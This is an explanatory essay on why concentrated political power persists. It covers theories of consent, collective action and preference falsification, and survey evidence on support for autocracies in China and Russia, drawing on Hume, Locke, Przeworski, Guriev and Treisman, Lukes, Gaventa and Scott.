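# Consent to concentrated political power and the stability of passive acquiescence

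## What consent and acquiescence mean, and why small groups can rule

For most of recorded history, a few people have ruled many others who had no part in choosing them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), thought nothing in human affairs more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. The governed outnumber their rulers and should win a contest of strength, yet they usually obey. Their obedience is most puzzling where power is concentrated, meaning that a small group makes the decisions that bind everyone and no other body can reliably stop or remove it.

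Hume argued that rulers have only opinion to support them. He meant mainly two beliefs. The first is that people gain from having a government, and gain as much from the current one as from any other that could easily replace it. The second is that the ruler has a right to rule, which people tend to grant to any government that is old enough. He also included a belief in the right to property, but gave it less weight than some writers of his day did. He treated fear, greed and affection as secondary. A tyrant can physically overpower very few people himself, so any further power he has depends on what his subjects think of him, or on what each of them presumes the others think. Hume granted that a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but the emperor needed a willing praetorian guard to do it. In the hardest cases for Hume's claim, then, rule rests on the opinion of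 the soldiers rather than the public, and a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials becomes an explanation in its own right.

The arrangement that puzzled Hume is common today. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, compiles ratings of political institutions from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Based on these ratings, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts 74 per cent of the world's population, about 6 billion people, in autocracies at the end of 2025. Of these, 2.3 billion live in closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive and lack basic freedoms of expression and association. Another 3.8 billion live in electoral autocracies, which hold such elections, but the elections are not free and fair enough, or the surrounding freedoms not strong enough, to count as democratic.

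The figure of 6 billion is uncertain, partly because countries near the dividing line could be classified either way. Nord and colleagues estimate that there are 92 autocracies, with a range of 84 to 105, and 87 democracies. They class India as an electoral autocracy, and India alone accounts for 1.4 billion people, according to Our World in Data, which uses the same classification. Even if India were counted as a democracy, more than half of humanity would still live under autocracy. Electoral autocracies also differ in how far courts, parties or voters can check the ruler, so not all 6 billion live under concentrated power in the strict sense. Because the classification is based on institutions, it doesn't show what the 6 billion think of their governments.

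### What counts as consent

One explanation for why small groups can rule is that the people they rule have consented. Whether they have depends on what counts as consent. A. John Simmons's entry *Consent* (1998) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds. Express consent is given explicitly, in speech or writing, or by a direct sign such as a raised hand. Tacit consent is given through other acts, or through silence or inaction, provided that the person faces a clear choice free of coercion. For example, a committee member who says nothing when the chair asks for objections has tacitly consented. Hypothetical consent is consent that people did not give but would have given under some stated condition.

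Hypothetical consent can mean what perfectly rational people would accept, what real people would have accepted if pressed, or what a person would have accepted had she been able to answer, as when a surgeon treats an unconscious accident victim. Simmons regards only the surgeon's case as a real appeal to consent. The other versions amount to arguing that an arrangement is good, which it can be without anyone's agreement. Jean Hampton raised a related objection to John Rawls and others who rely on hypothetical consent. She thought their approach implies a Platonic view of authority, after Plato's proposal that especially wise and virtuous people should rule. This worry matters particularly for autocracies, since the spokesman of any competent dictatorship can claim that reasonable subjects would have consented.

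People rarely give express consent to a government outside naturalisation ceremonies and oaths of office, so theorists who base authority on consent have had to find it in ordinary conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts Socrates' argument that his long residence in Athens showed he had made an agreement with its laws. John Locke gave the argument its best-known form in the seventeenth century. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he held that only a person's own consent can make him a subject, and that a father's promise cannot bind his son. Each generation must therefore consent afresh, and Locke held that people do so tacitly when they own land in a country, lodge there for a week or travel on its highways. He wrote that this consent in effect extends to everyone within the territory.

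Locke also set limits that people who borrow his argument tend to omit. A landowner who has consented only tacitly is free of the obligation once he gives up his land and leaves. Locke also required an express promise for membership in a country, so living quietly under its laws does not make someone a member. Even on his theory, a quiet resident has roughly the same obligations as a visiting foreigner.

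In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume argued that living in a country does not by itself show consent to its government. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real option of leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean. Staying on board does not mean that the man freely accepts the captain's authority. Some princes even forbade their subjects to leave.

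Hume's reply is best known for the ship, but another of his arguments applies more widely. He argued that a person can consent only to what he believes depends on his choice, and that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth and have never asked themselves whether to give it. This argument covers the merchant who could afford passage abroad as well as the peasant who could not. Hume considered consent the best foundation a government can have and objected only that it hardly ever occurs. He thought the nearest thing to real tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince and laws.

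Simmons lists five conditions for binding consent: the person must know what she is agreeing to, intend to agree, be competent, act voluntarily, and agree to something permissible. Residence usually fails the voluntariness condition, as in the argument about the ship, and the intention condition, as in the argument about the merchant. A defender of Locke can still argue that someone who uses a country's roads and courts owes something in return. That may be right, but people can owe something for benefits they received without having agreed to anything. Consent in the strict sense is agreement to be ruled, given by people who could have refused and who knew what they were agreeing to. By that standard, very few people who live quietly under autocracies have consented.

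### Approval, indifference, resignation and fear

Consent is different from legitimacy and acquiescence. Legitimacy here means that the ruled believe the ruler has a right to rule. (Philosophers also use the word to mean actually having that right, which is a separate, moral question.) Acquiescence means not resisting, whatever the reason.

Hume's examples show that people can obey a ruler they never chose, whether or not they consider him legitimate. A conquered people obeys its new dynasty at first out of fear and necessity. Several generations later, its descendants regard the same family as their lawful princes, though none of them thinks that anyone's agreement made it so. Hume also imagined a usurper who keeps his troops so disciplined that for ten or a dozen years nobody rebels or even complains, though the people privately detest him. They acquiesce in his rule without consenting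 to it or considering it legitimate.

Suppose a woman in such a country keeps the accounts at a bus depot. She pays her taxes, hangs out a flag on the national holiday, votes when there is only one serious candidate, and has never signed a petition. She may approve of the government because she thinks it has done well by her family, or she may be indifferent and rarely think about it. She may dislike it but be resigned to it because she believes nothing will change it. Or she may dislike it and think it could fall, but keep quiet because she fears for her job and her son. A neighbour, a foreign reporter and a secret policeman would see the same conduct in every case.

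The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who lived under Communist rule in Poland, argues in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) that the absence of protest is uninformative when people cannot object. An observer can infer from riots in Paris that many people reject the government, but cannot tell from quiet in Beijing whether people are content or frightened. Silence is stronger evidence of contentment where it is easier to object, so a quiet year in Denmark is better evidence than a quiet year in Turkmenistan.

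The bookkeeper's motives may be mixed and unclear even to her. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, lists fear of punishment, habit, and unreasoned attachment to community or nation among the ordinary sources of obedience, and these mix. Przeworski describes how fear turns into habit until people no longer notice it as fear. He recalls visiting a dean at the University of Havana who taught Marx's *Capital*. When his companion asked whether she believed what Marx wrote, she looked blank and answered that it was on the programme, so she taught it. Przeworski does not claim to know whether she was frightened or merely conforming, and she may not have known herself.

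### Why people who want change may stay at home

Even if nearly everyone wanted a ruler gone, they might not act. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share, because each member enjoys the result whether or not he helped. Gordon Tullock applied this reasoning to revolt in "The Paradox of Revolution" (1971).

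An invented case shows the arithmetic. In a country of 10 million people, the fall of the regime would be worth $20,000 to each person, or $200 billion in all, and those who stay indoors get their $20,000 along with everyone else. Let one additional protester have a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, which is generous. By going out she also runs a 2 per cent risk of prison, a loss that she values at $200,000. Write *p* for her chance of being decisive, *G* for her own gain from success, *q* for the added risk of punishment and *L* for the loss if it comes. If she considers only herself, she joins when

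*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*

The left side is $20,000 divided by 100,000, or 20 cents. The right side is 2 per cent of $200,000, or $4,000. Marching would be worthwhile only if she had a one in five chance of personally deciding the revolution. Tullock concluded that the public benefit hardly enters into the decision, and that people respond to private rewards and risks, such as a post in the new government, the excitement of taking part, and the danger of arrest.

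This is too strong as a prediction, because people do revolt. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the protester cares about nobody else. If she valued each compatriot's gain at a little more than one five-hundredth of her own, the total gain would be large enough that even a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing it would outweigh the $4,000. Przeworski objects to the multiplication itself. The formula gives the same value to a person who hates the regime intensely but sees almost no hope as to one who cares mildly and sees a good chance. He finds it implausible that the two would value their situations equally, because the person without hope feels impotent and perhaps angry.

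The formula also treats *p* and *q* as fixed, but both depend on how many others turn out. Police can arrest all of ten marchers but very few of a million. In an earlier working paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Przeworski described the choice facing a member of a ruling bloc who is considering a move against the regime, where *k* people are needed for success. If he moves and fewer than *k* − 1 others join him, he suffers badly. If enough join, he is on the winning side and can expect a reward. If he stays put, he keeps his place in power if the move fails and loses if it succeeds without him. His best course depends on what he expects the others to do. His behaviour can therefore reverse within days, on a rumour or on news that the leader is dying, even if his interests stay the same. For the same reason, Przeworski thought that a loss of legitimacy matters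 little while it stays private, and begins to matter when people show it by mass unrest or non-compliance.

Przeworski's problem differs from Olson's. Olson's citizen stays at home even when she is certain that others will march, because she will share the benefit anyway, whereas Przeworski's insider would join if he were certain that enough others would. Ordinary protesters probably face some of both problems, since a new regime can give jobs and honours to a few hundred people at most, and the rest get only the shared benefit.

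Hume had already recognized the role of expectations. He wrote that a bold man at the head of an army or faction can often rule a population a hundred times larger than his following, provided that he prevents the population from communicating openly and gives it no time to assemble. Even the men who carry out his orders may wish for his fall, and he is safe only because they do not know one another's intentions. This fits the remark in Hume's earlier essay about the presumed opinion of others. A ruler can survive without much support or legitimacy as long as each person expects the rest to obey. Preference falsification, in which people publicly state political preferences they do not privately hold, helps maintain that expectation.

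### Two meanings of stability

Calling a regime stable can mean that it has lasted or that it could survive a shock, such as a lost war, a slump or the death of its leader. A long period of quiet shows that a regime has lasted, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the regime could survive a shock. In Hume's example, a usurper rules for a dozen years without a murmur from the people, yet they receive their native prince with joy when he returns with an army raised abroad.

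Communist Poland is a real example of this. Przeworski writes that most Poles opposed the regime but took for granted that Soviet troops would step in to save it. The number of opponents began to matter only after people saw that Moscow was no longer able or willing to send troops. The regime's decades of survival had been good evidence of Soviet intentions, but not of what would happen once those intentions changed.

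A regime can become more stable the longer it lasts, as a conqueror's descendants gradually become lawful princes. But time does not reliably have this effect. The house of Lancaster held the English throne for about sixty years, yet Hume noted that supporters of the rival house of York seemed to multiply daily throughout that period.

How a country with little open opposition would respond to a shock depends partly on why its people are quiet. People who approve of a government because it has made them richer may change their minds in a long slump. Indifferent people have little reason to act until a measure such as conscription affects their own households. If people are resigned, the danger to the government is an event that makes an alternative look possible, as the Soviet change of course did in Poland. If they are afraid, the danger is any sign that the police or the army will no longer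 carry out the punishments.

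## The view that people support the regimes they live under

The simplest explanation for a lack of protest is that most people are satisfied with their government. On this view, foreign critics pay too much attention to how a ruler took office and too little to what he has done since. Many people in autocracies remember poverty, disorder or national humiliation, and they credit their present rulers with ending it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vilified abroad, popular at home* quotes a supporter of the Chinese Communist Party whose test of a government is whether it delivers "political stability, social progress, and better lives". Someone who thinks her government passes that test doesn't want it to fall, so she never considers whether protesting would be worth the risk.

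Polls give this view considerable support. In *Support for government in China*, Hickel cites the 2018 World Values Survey, in which 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents expressed a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. He also cites a 2024 survey in which 91 per cent said the government serves most people rather than a small group. He concludes that Chinese people regard their government much more highly than Westerners tend to assume.

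*Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Vladimir Putin's approval stayed above 80 per cent for almost four years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It then fell sharply in 2018 after an unpopular pension reform. *The Return of Dictatorship* (Ekiert and Dasanaike, 2024) cites polls by the Levada Center, a Russian research group, that put his approval at 71 per cent before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and 87 per cent in September 2024. By April 2026 even the official rating had noticeably declined, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Putin's approval seems to respond to what he does, since it rose after conquest and fell after the pension reform.

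These figures all record what people were willing to tell an interviewer, which is why Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, prefers the term "expressed support". Even if the answers are mostly honest, it matters why people approve and whether they would still approve if they knew more.

### Support earned by results

Performance legitimacy is a belief in the ruler's right to rule that rests on results. It takes several steps for results to produce this belief. A farmer in inland China who had no medical insurance in 2005 but had it by 2011, for example, has to notice the change and credit the government rather than her own work or luck. She also has to expect these rulers to keep providing such things at least as well as anyone who might replace them. At that point she holds roughly the first of Hume's two beliefs, the one about benefits. She considers the government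 legitimate in the sense used here only if she also comes to think that a government with this record deserves to rule.

The best evidence on the early steps comes from surveys that Harvard's Ash Center designed and a Chinese polling company carried out. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on eight waves between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 face-to-face interviews in towns and villages. Interviewers asked people to rate each level of government's performance from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table gives the percentage who answered 3 or 4.

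| Level of government | 2003 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

The central government had little room to improve, and most of the gain came at lower levels of government, where people deal with officials in person. Among those who had taken a problem to local officials in the past year, the share who said the officials had completely resolved it rose from 19 per cent in 2004 to 56 per cent in 2016.

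Cunningham and his co-authors then looked for the cause. From 2003 a new leadership directed money towards the poor interior, and the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 per cent in 2005 to 83 per cent in 2011. If services produce satisfaction, it should have risen most among the people who gained most, and it did. In the countryside, the average rating of township government rose by 0.76 points among people with below-median incomes and by 0.42 among the better off. People were also more satisfied where the local government spent more of its budget on education, health and welfare, where roads were better, and where the gap between urban and rural incomes was smaller. Once the researchers controlled for these three factors, the extra gains in satisfaction among poor and inland people largely disappeared, as one would expect if services had produced them.

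Opinion also moved against the government. After a train disaster at Wenzhou and a run of corruption scandals in 2011, only 35 per cent of respondents called local officials clean, down from 43 per cent two years earlier. By 2016, three years into Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption, 65 per cent called them clean. In a separate survey in June 2016, people's opinions of the local air correlated with the pollution measured in their city on the same day. People who thought the air was bad also rated the government lower on protecting the environment.

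This is good evidence that Chinese citizens judge their government partly on things they can see for themselves. But the survey left out migrants, and Turiel told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that a representative sample of China is always hard to obtain. Satisfaction with township government also rose by 15 points between January 2015 and March 2016, which is faster than roads or clinics usually improve, so something else must also have affected the answers. The interviewers asked about performance, and a respondent can be pleased with a new clinic without having an opinion on whether the Party has a right to govern, or whether another government would have built the clinic sooner.

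This kind of support depends on continued results. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people used to improvement will expect more, and that those who praise officials for good policies may blame them for failures. China's recent slowdown partly tests this. Dong, Kafura and colleagues surveyed the public between April and June 2025, during a property slump and weak consumer spending, and found that people were still generally confident in the economy (*Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*). Truex sees growing economic dissatisfaction and concern about fairness, but also enough general support to give the Party some leeway in a crisis. A few bad years evidently don't erase the support built by several decades of growth, though nobody knows how many would.

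### How a ruler can seem competent

The Ash Center results suggest that governments earn support by governing well. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman agree that many autocrats are popular but think that some have not earned it. They argue that such rulers survive by leading people to believe, "rationally but incorrectly", that they are competent. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) presents a model in which a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and the public cannot tell which. People see their own living standards, which are better on average under a competent ruler but also depend on luck, and they hear state propaganda that blames bad years on outside events. A small group of educated and well-connected people, the informed elite, knows the truth and can publish it. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows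 him.

An incompetent ruler therefore has to keep the elite quiet. He can censor independent media, or he can co-opt those who know he is incompetent, buying their silence with jobs, contracts or bribes. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) adds that he can also equip the police to put down a revolt. Each option costs money he could have spent on living standards, which the public also watches. In Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, censorship and co-optation are substitutes, since a bribed journalist does not need to be censored, while propaganda works better alongside either of them. Incompetent rulers in this model stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large.

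Censorship helps a ruler only as long as people underestimate it, and a hypothetical example shows how this can leave a rational public wrong about him. People at first think the ruler is as likely to be competent as not, and that a bad year happens 20 per cent of the time under a competent ruler and 60 per cent of the time under an incompetent one. After a bad year, the chance that he is competent falls to 25 per cent. People then find no criticism of him in the newspapers. If they believe an incompetent ruler could silence the press only one time in five, this is strong evidence in his favour, and the chance that he is competent rises to about 63 per cent. It rises only to about 27 per cent if they believe he could do so nine times in ten, because they would then expect little criticism even of an incompetent ruler.

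The rulers whom Guriev and Treisman call informational autocrats hide their censorship and avoid open violence, which would damage the image they depend on. Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore left much of the censoring to the boards of newspaper companies whose shareholders he had co-opted. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until its allies could take them over. Lee recalled that after the Tiananmen Square massacre, he told China's premier how he had once dealt with a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity, warning the parents about dysentery, and waiting.

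To show that autocrats have moved away from terror, Guriev and Treisman collected records on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62 per cent had more than ten political killings a year, against 28 per cent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent for the 1970s group to 16 per cent for the 2000s group. Human rights groups became better at finding abuses over the same period, so the real fall may be larger. Guriev and Treisman also counted words in leaders' broadcast speeches. Words about violence made up 1.41 per cent of the total for seven openly violent dictators but 0.51 per cent for five informational autocrats, close to the 0.65 per cent for democratic leaders.

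Violence would also fall if rulers had simply become better at governing. The evidence for deception in particular comes from the Gallup World Poll of 2006 to 2017, in which university graduates stand in for the informed elite. If rulers are hiding their failures from the public, graduates should see more censorship and approve less of the leader. Guriev and Treisman found that graduates were as likely as others to call the media free in countries with a free press, but up to 8 percentage points less likely in heavily censored countries. Graduates were also less likely to approve of the leadership in autocracies, though not in established democracies. Even in autocracies, they were more satisfied with their own lives than others were.

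These differences are in the right direction but small, and a university education changes more than what a person knows. Graduates may care more about free speech, or need the state's help less. Graduates also approved less of their leaders in flawed democracies, so the difference is not unique to autocracies. The poll shows that better-educated people in autocracies are more critical, but not that everyone else would agree with them if they had the same information.

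The move away from terror may also have been temporary. Guriev and Treisman's records of killings stop in 2015. Ekiert and Dasanaike describe a drift back to open dictatorship since then, in which rulers jail or assault opponents and have dropped the democratic façade. Of fifteen European and Central Asian countries that were competitive or full autocracies in 2005, they count eight as absolute dictatorships now. Nord and colleagues report that torture of political opponents grew substantially worse in 33 countries in 2025. Russia was one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples of rule by manipulation, but Guriev told Project Syndicate that Putin abandoned that model for fear and crude repression once the invasion of Ukraine went wrong. A ruler can evidently use manipulation while things go well and keep force in reserve. Treisman notes on the website Re:Russia that Russia still has fewer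 political prisoners and killings than many twentieth-century military and one-party dictatorships did.

### Approval that depends on seeming approved

People may also approve of a leader because they think everyone else does. Buckley and colleagues tested this in four surveys in Russia between November 2020 and September 2021. Three were nationally representative, with about 1,300 to 1,550 respondents each, and the other was an online survey of about 16,300 people designed to represent Russia's regions. Putin's ratings at the time were high by most standards but low for him, so the researchers could truthfully describe them as good or bad news.

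Researchers randomly assigned respondents to three groups. The first group answered how much they supported the activities of the President of Russia. Before answering the same question, the second group read that two-thirds of Russians supported him, a strong and stable majority. The third group instead read that only two-thirds did, the lowest level in recent years.

The good news had no detectable effect in any survey. The bad news lowered support by 8, 6, 7 and 11 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest survey. The 6-point result is statistically weak on its own. Most of the shift was from "mainly support" to "mainly do not support", while the share who supported him completely hardly changed.

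The researchers also tested whether the bad news had changed people's minds or only made existing critics feel safer about speaking up. Straight after the news about the ratings, the large survey included a list experiment. It asked people how many politicians on a short list they supported, without asking which ones, and only some people's lists included the Russian president. Comparing the answers to the two versions gives an estimate of his support without anyone having to reveal their own view. By this measure the bad news lowered his support by 12 points, almost the same as when people answered directly, so the researchers concluded that people had changed their minds. They may have wanted to agree with the majority, or they may have reasoned that a president whose ratings are at a record low must have done something wrong.

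Some simple algebra shows what follows if approval feeds on itself. Let *b* be the approval that a leader would have if nobody cared what others thought, *s* the approval that people believe he has, and *c* the number of points that actual approval gains for each point of *s*. Actual approval *a* is then

*a* = *b* + *c* × *s*

When people know the true figure, *s* equals *a*, and the equation becomes *a* = *b* / (1 − *c*). If *b* is 36 per cent and *c* is 0.4, approval settles at 60 per cent. If a pension reform then lowers *b* by 6 points, approval falls by 10 points, to 50 per cent, because each loss that people hear about causes a further one. If the leader can hide the first loss, so that people go on believing the figure is 60, approval falls only to 54 per cent.

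These numbers are invented, and the experiment doesn't supply a value for *c*, because both groups read the same figure, two-thirds, presented differently. The good news also had no effect, so the equation probably describes losses better than gains. But it explains why even a popular ruler would rig an election or harass a pollster. It also means that when 80 per cent of people approve of a ruler, they haven't all reached that view independently. Buckley and colleagues call such support fragile. They expect it to collapse faster than support based on ideological agreement, since people who approve because others do may all withdraw their approval together.

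### Whether power can shape what people want

The sociologist Steven Lukes raised a deeper objection in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Political scientists had studied power by looking at who won open disagreements over decisions, and others had added the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes argued that both approaches miss a "third dimension" of power, the ability to shape what people believe and want so that they never form a grievance. On his account, rulers succeed most when people accept their place because they can't imagine another or think the existing order is natural. Surveys would then find people content, but the rulers' power would have produced the contentment that was supposed to justify it.

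One of Lukes's examples came from a democracy. The political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel was the dominant employer, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that the company had delayed action largely through its reputation for power, without having to campaign against a law. Lukes assumed that people would rather not be poisoned, so he treated the silence in Gary as an effect of power.

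Guriev and Treisman describe a more limited form of manipulation. By their account, Hitler and Stalin tried to replace people's goals and values, whereas an informational autocrat tries only to convince people that he is serving them well. A Russian who wants good hospitals and wrongly believes that Putin has provided them still has her own goals, so accurate news about hospitals could change her mind. The same news would not change the mind of someone brought up to believe that the leader's greatness matters more than hospitals. Both cases fit Lukes's definition of the third dimension of power, but the first is much easier to detect because an outsider can check whether the Russian's belief is true.

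The usual objection to Lukes's argument is that someone has to decide what people would want if power had not shaped them. Lukes answered that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were free of the other party's power. Like hypothetical consent, this is a claim about an imagined choice, and it can be abused in a similar way. An exile can claim that contented subjects would reject their ruler if they could think freely, whether or not this is true.

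Defenders of popular autocracies also reply that outside influences shape everyone's preferences. Schools in democracies teach children to revere the constitution, parties tell supporters what to think about tariffs, and companies spend heavily on advertising. Guriev and Treisman concede that democratic public relations are sometimes hard to distinguish from propaganda. On the defenders' view, influence alone cannot make support worthless, because it would make elections worthless too.

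That reply is right but incomplete, because it leaves out whether anyone can answer the influence. American voters hear from rival parties that have strong reasons to expose each other's lies. A Singaporean who read a newspaper controlled by Lee's allies heard mostly one side and might not have known it. Support is better informed where critics can reach the same audience, and where people would keep their opinion after learning how they formed it. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when the pressure on them eases. He pointed to low-caste Hindus in India, many of whom converted to other religions when they had the chance, which suggests that they had never fully accepted their rank.

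Researchers can look for informed support in a similar way while a regime is still in place, by asking whether approval follows facts that the government cannot hide, and whether people who gain access to independent news, ideally by chance, still approve. In China, opinion of local services and local air quality follows such facts well. Opinion of the central government is harder to judge. It has the highest ratings, but few people deal with it directly, and Truex describes a strategy in which it presents itself as clean and blames corrupt local officials for problems. The Russian experiments suggest that some of Putin's support was shallow, since one discouraging sentence about his ratings, with no news about his performance, removed it.

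Even well-informed approval of an autocrat would not be consent in the strict sense, because the people who approve of him could not have refused him. Their approval may not be what keeps him in office either. Ekiert and Dasanaike accept that Chinese, Russian and Salvadoran citizens on average express support for their leaders, but doubt that those leaders would fall if the citizens changed their minds.

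## The view that most people are indifferent or resigned

On this view, most people in autocracies care mainly about work, family and money, as people do elsewhere, and treat the government as a fixed part of their surroundings. Some are indifferent to who rules, and others are resigned to a government they dislike. A ruler does not have to persuade or frighten either group every day to keep them from protesting. High approval ratings may include many people who neither support the regime nor secretly oppose it, because people answer pollsters' questions about the president even if they haven't thought about him for weeks.

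### What models of autocracy leave out

Przeworski's critique, *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, argues that most theorists of autocracy have little to say about people who are indifferent or resigned. In the standard model, a dictator stays in office through some mix of co-optation, censorship, propaganda and repression, and citizens revolt if they conclude that he is bad enough or that enough others will join them. Guriev and Treisman's model is one version of this.

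Przeworski doubts the assumption that autocracies are brittle and survive only by misleading or repressing people. Autocratic governments also collect garbage, direct traffic, issue dog licences and mend potholes, and he sees no reason to treat everything they do as a tactic for survival. He rejects the idea that citizens have an attitude towards the regime at every moment of their lives, since "ordinary people are not politically hyperactive in any regime". Not everyone hates repression, either. Many Poles supported the antisemitic campaign of 1968, and many Soviet workers supported Stalin's purges of officials they resented.

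Przeworski also objects that these models treat good and bad times as luck, which the ruler can only hide or explain away, when real rulers also try to produce good times. Average incomes in China have risen sixfold since 1978, and he thinks that a peasant from Chongqing who now lives in a well-kept city flat can see this without propaganda. He knows of no evidence that manipulating information has ever saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen. This is a serious challenge to Guriev and Treisman, but it is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same ruler without the censorship.

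Przeworski instead stresses performance, habit and the lack of alternatives. Most Poles obeyed because they saw no alternative while they expected Soviet troops to intervene. When people obey for this reason, learning that their neighbours also dislike the regime changes little. Democracy is usually out of reach, so people hope for a better autocrat. Przeworski suggests they may consider a different kind of regime only after all the autocrats have failed.

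Przeworski illustrates habit with a Polish joke. At a Communist Party meeting late on a Friday, everyone wants to go home, and everyone except Comrade Kowalski has given an opinion on American imperialism. The secretary asks whether he has no opinion. Kowalski replies that he has one but doesn't know if he agrees with it. In Przeworski's reading, the secretary is showing the people in the room that their beliefs don't matter, rather than trying to change their minds. Someone who has sat through enough of these meetings may stop asking herself what she believes.

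Przeworski relies largely on his own memories, ethnographies and novels, and he admits he does not know how to repair the models. Habit and a lack of alternatives explain why people stay quiet, but an observer can't use them to predict which regime will fall next. He also acknowledges that some people sincerely believed in the Party. One of his lifelong friends would still exclaim, after half a litre of vodka, that the Party was always right.

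### Rulers who prefer people to stay at home

Przeworski quotes Tom Pepinsky, a political scientist who studies Malaysia. When Pepinsky (2017) wrote *Everyday Authoritarianism is Boring and Tolerable*, the same coalition had governed Malaysia for six decades without losing a general election. The government could detain people without trial, and its business allies owned most of the press. Yet people went to work, worried about getting their children into good schools and grumbled about taxes. Even vocal critics were more likely to be frustrated than killed. Pepinsky thought Americans missed this because they pictured every dictatorship as totalitarian, with jackbooted police and desperate poverty.

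Pepinsky concluded that people will "absolutely" tolerate authoritarian rule. Most people endorse democratic values when asked, but they also care about many other things, and democracy can become a lower priority when the streets are orderly and the economy works. Corruption, cronyism and inequality, which turn people against autocrats, are also common in democracies. In a later post, *If American Democracy Collapsed, You Almost Certainly Wouldn't Notice It* (2020), he wrote that for most people, in most cases, life is basically the same under democracy and authoritarianism.

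This claim about majorities would mean little to a Uyghur family in Xinjiang with a relative in a detention camp, and a majority may find a regime tolerable partly because other people suffer the worst of it. In *Everyday Authoritarianism is Maddening and Stupid* (2025), written early in Donald Trump's second presidency, Pepinsky said he had been wrong to think that people would barely notice the end of a democracy. He now thought that citizens see what is happening and find it maddening to hear lies that everyone knows to be lies. He still expected them to put up with it and to welcome anyone who offered order. This is closer to resignation than to the indifference he mostly described in his first post.

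Some rulers want their subjects to be passive. The sociologist Juan Linz made this part of his definition of an authoritarian regime in a 1964 essay on Franco's Spain. Such a regime allows limited pluralism, so the church, business and the army keep some independence. Its leaders share a general outlook but have no elaborate ideology, and except at certain stages they make little effort to mobilise the population. Totalitarian rulers have an ideology that covers all of life, and they use a mass party to make people march, study and denounce one another. People could get into trouble for missing a parade under Stalin, whereas Franco's government was mostly content for them to stay at home.

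Mobilising a population takes substantial resources, including youth leagues, party cells and people to record absences, but it gives a ruler people trained to act on his behalf. Linz's categories are ideal types, and regimes drift between them. Franco's regime began with a fascist movement that he later sidelined, and the Soviet Union kept its compulsory parades long after most of the marchers had lost their enthusiasm.

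### Whether defeat changes what people want

Some people stay quiet even when they have serious grievances. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in the Appalachian mountains of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company held most of the land, and poor families lived above rich mineral deposits. Outsiders often attributed the families' silence to a fatalistic mountain culture. Gaventa pointed out that miners there had organised and gone on strike between 1929 and 1933, and that the coal companies and local authorities had defeated them with evictions, blacklists and violence.

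Gaventa thought that defeats like this one lead to silence in stages. People who challenge the company lose their jobs or homes, so others sensibly decide not to try. After enough defeats, they assume they will lose and stop considering each new chance. They may then ask for less, because it is painful to keep wanting what they cannot have. They also lose practice in organising and arguing about politics, and their children grow up without hearing anyone make demands. By then the company seldom has to punish anybody. Gaventa was applying Lukes's third dimension of power, but he added a history of how people came to lower their demands.

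The earlier strikes are good evidence that the valley's quiet was not a fixed trait. It is harder to show that people had come to want less, because a miner who still wanted a union but feared eviction would have been just as quiet. Gaventa later warned against making too much of the quiet, arguing in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2019) that commentators on Trump's support in Appalachia had overlooked widespread rural resistance there, past and present.

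The political scientist and anthropologist James Scott doubted that the poor had resigned themselves as fully as Gaventa suggested. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived for about two years in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, which Pepinsky later found placid. Combine harvesters had taken away much of the poorer villagers' paid work. They worked slowly, stole sacks of rice, damaged machines at night and ruined the reputations of rich farmers through gossip, but they did not riot or petition. Groups of women delayed planting for farmers who had hired the combines. Villagers also handed over much less of the official Islamic tithe than they owed.

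In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott answered Gaventa directly. He distinguished the claim that poor people come to believe their position is just from the weaker claim that they come to think it is inevitable. He rejected the first and thought even the second went too far. Serfs and slaves who had never seen another social order could still imagine their own turned upside down, and did so in songs, folk tales and carnivals.

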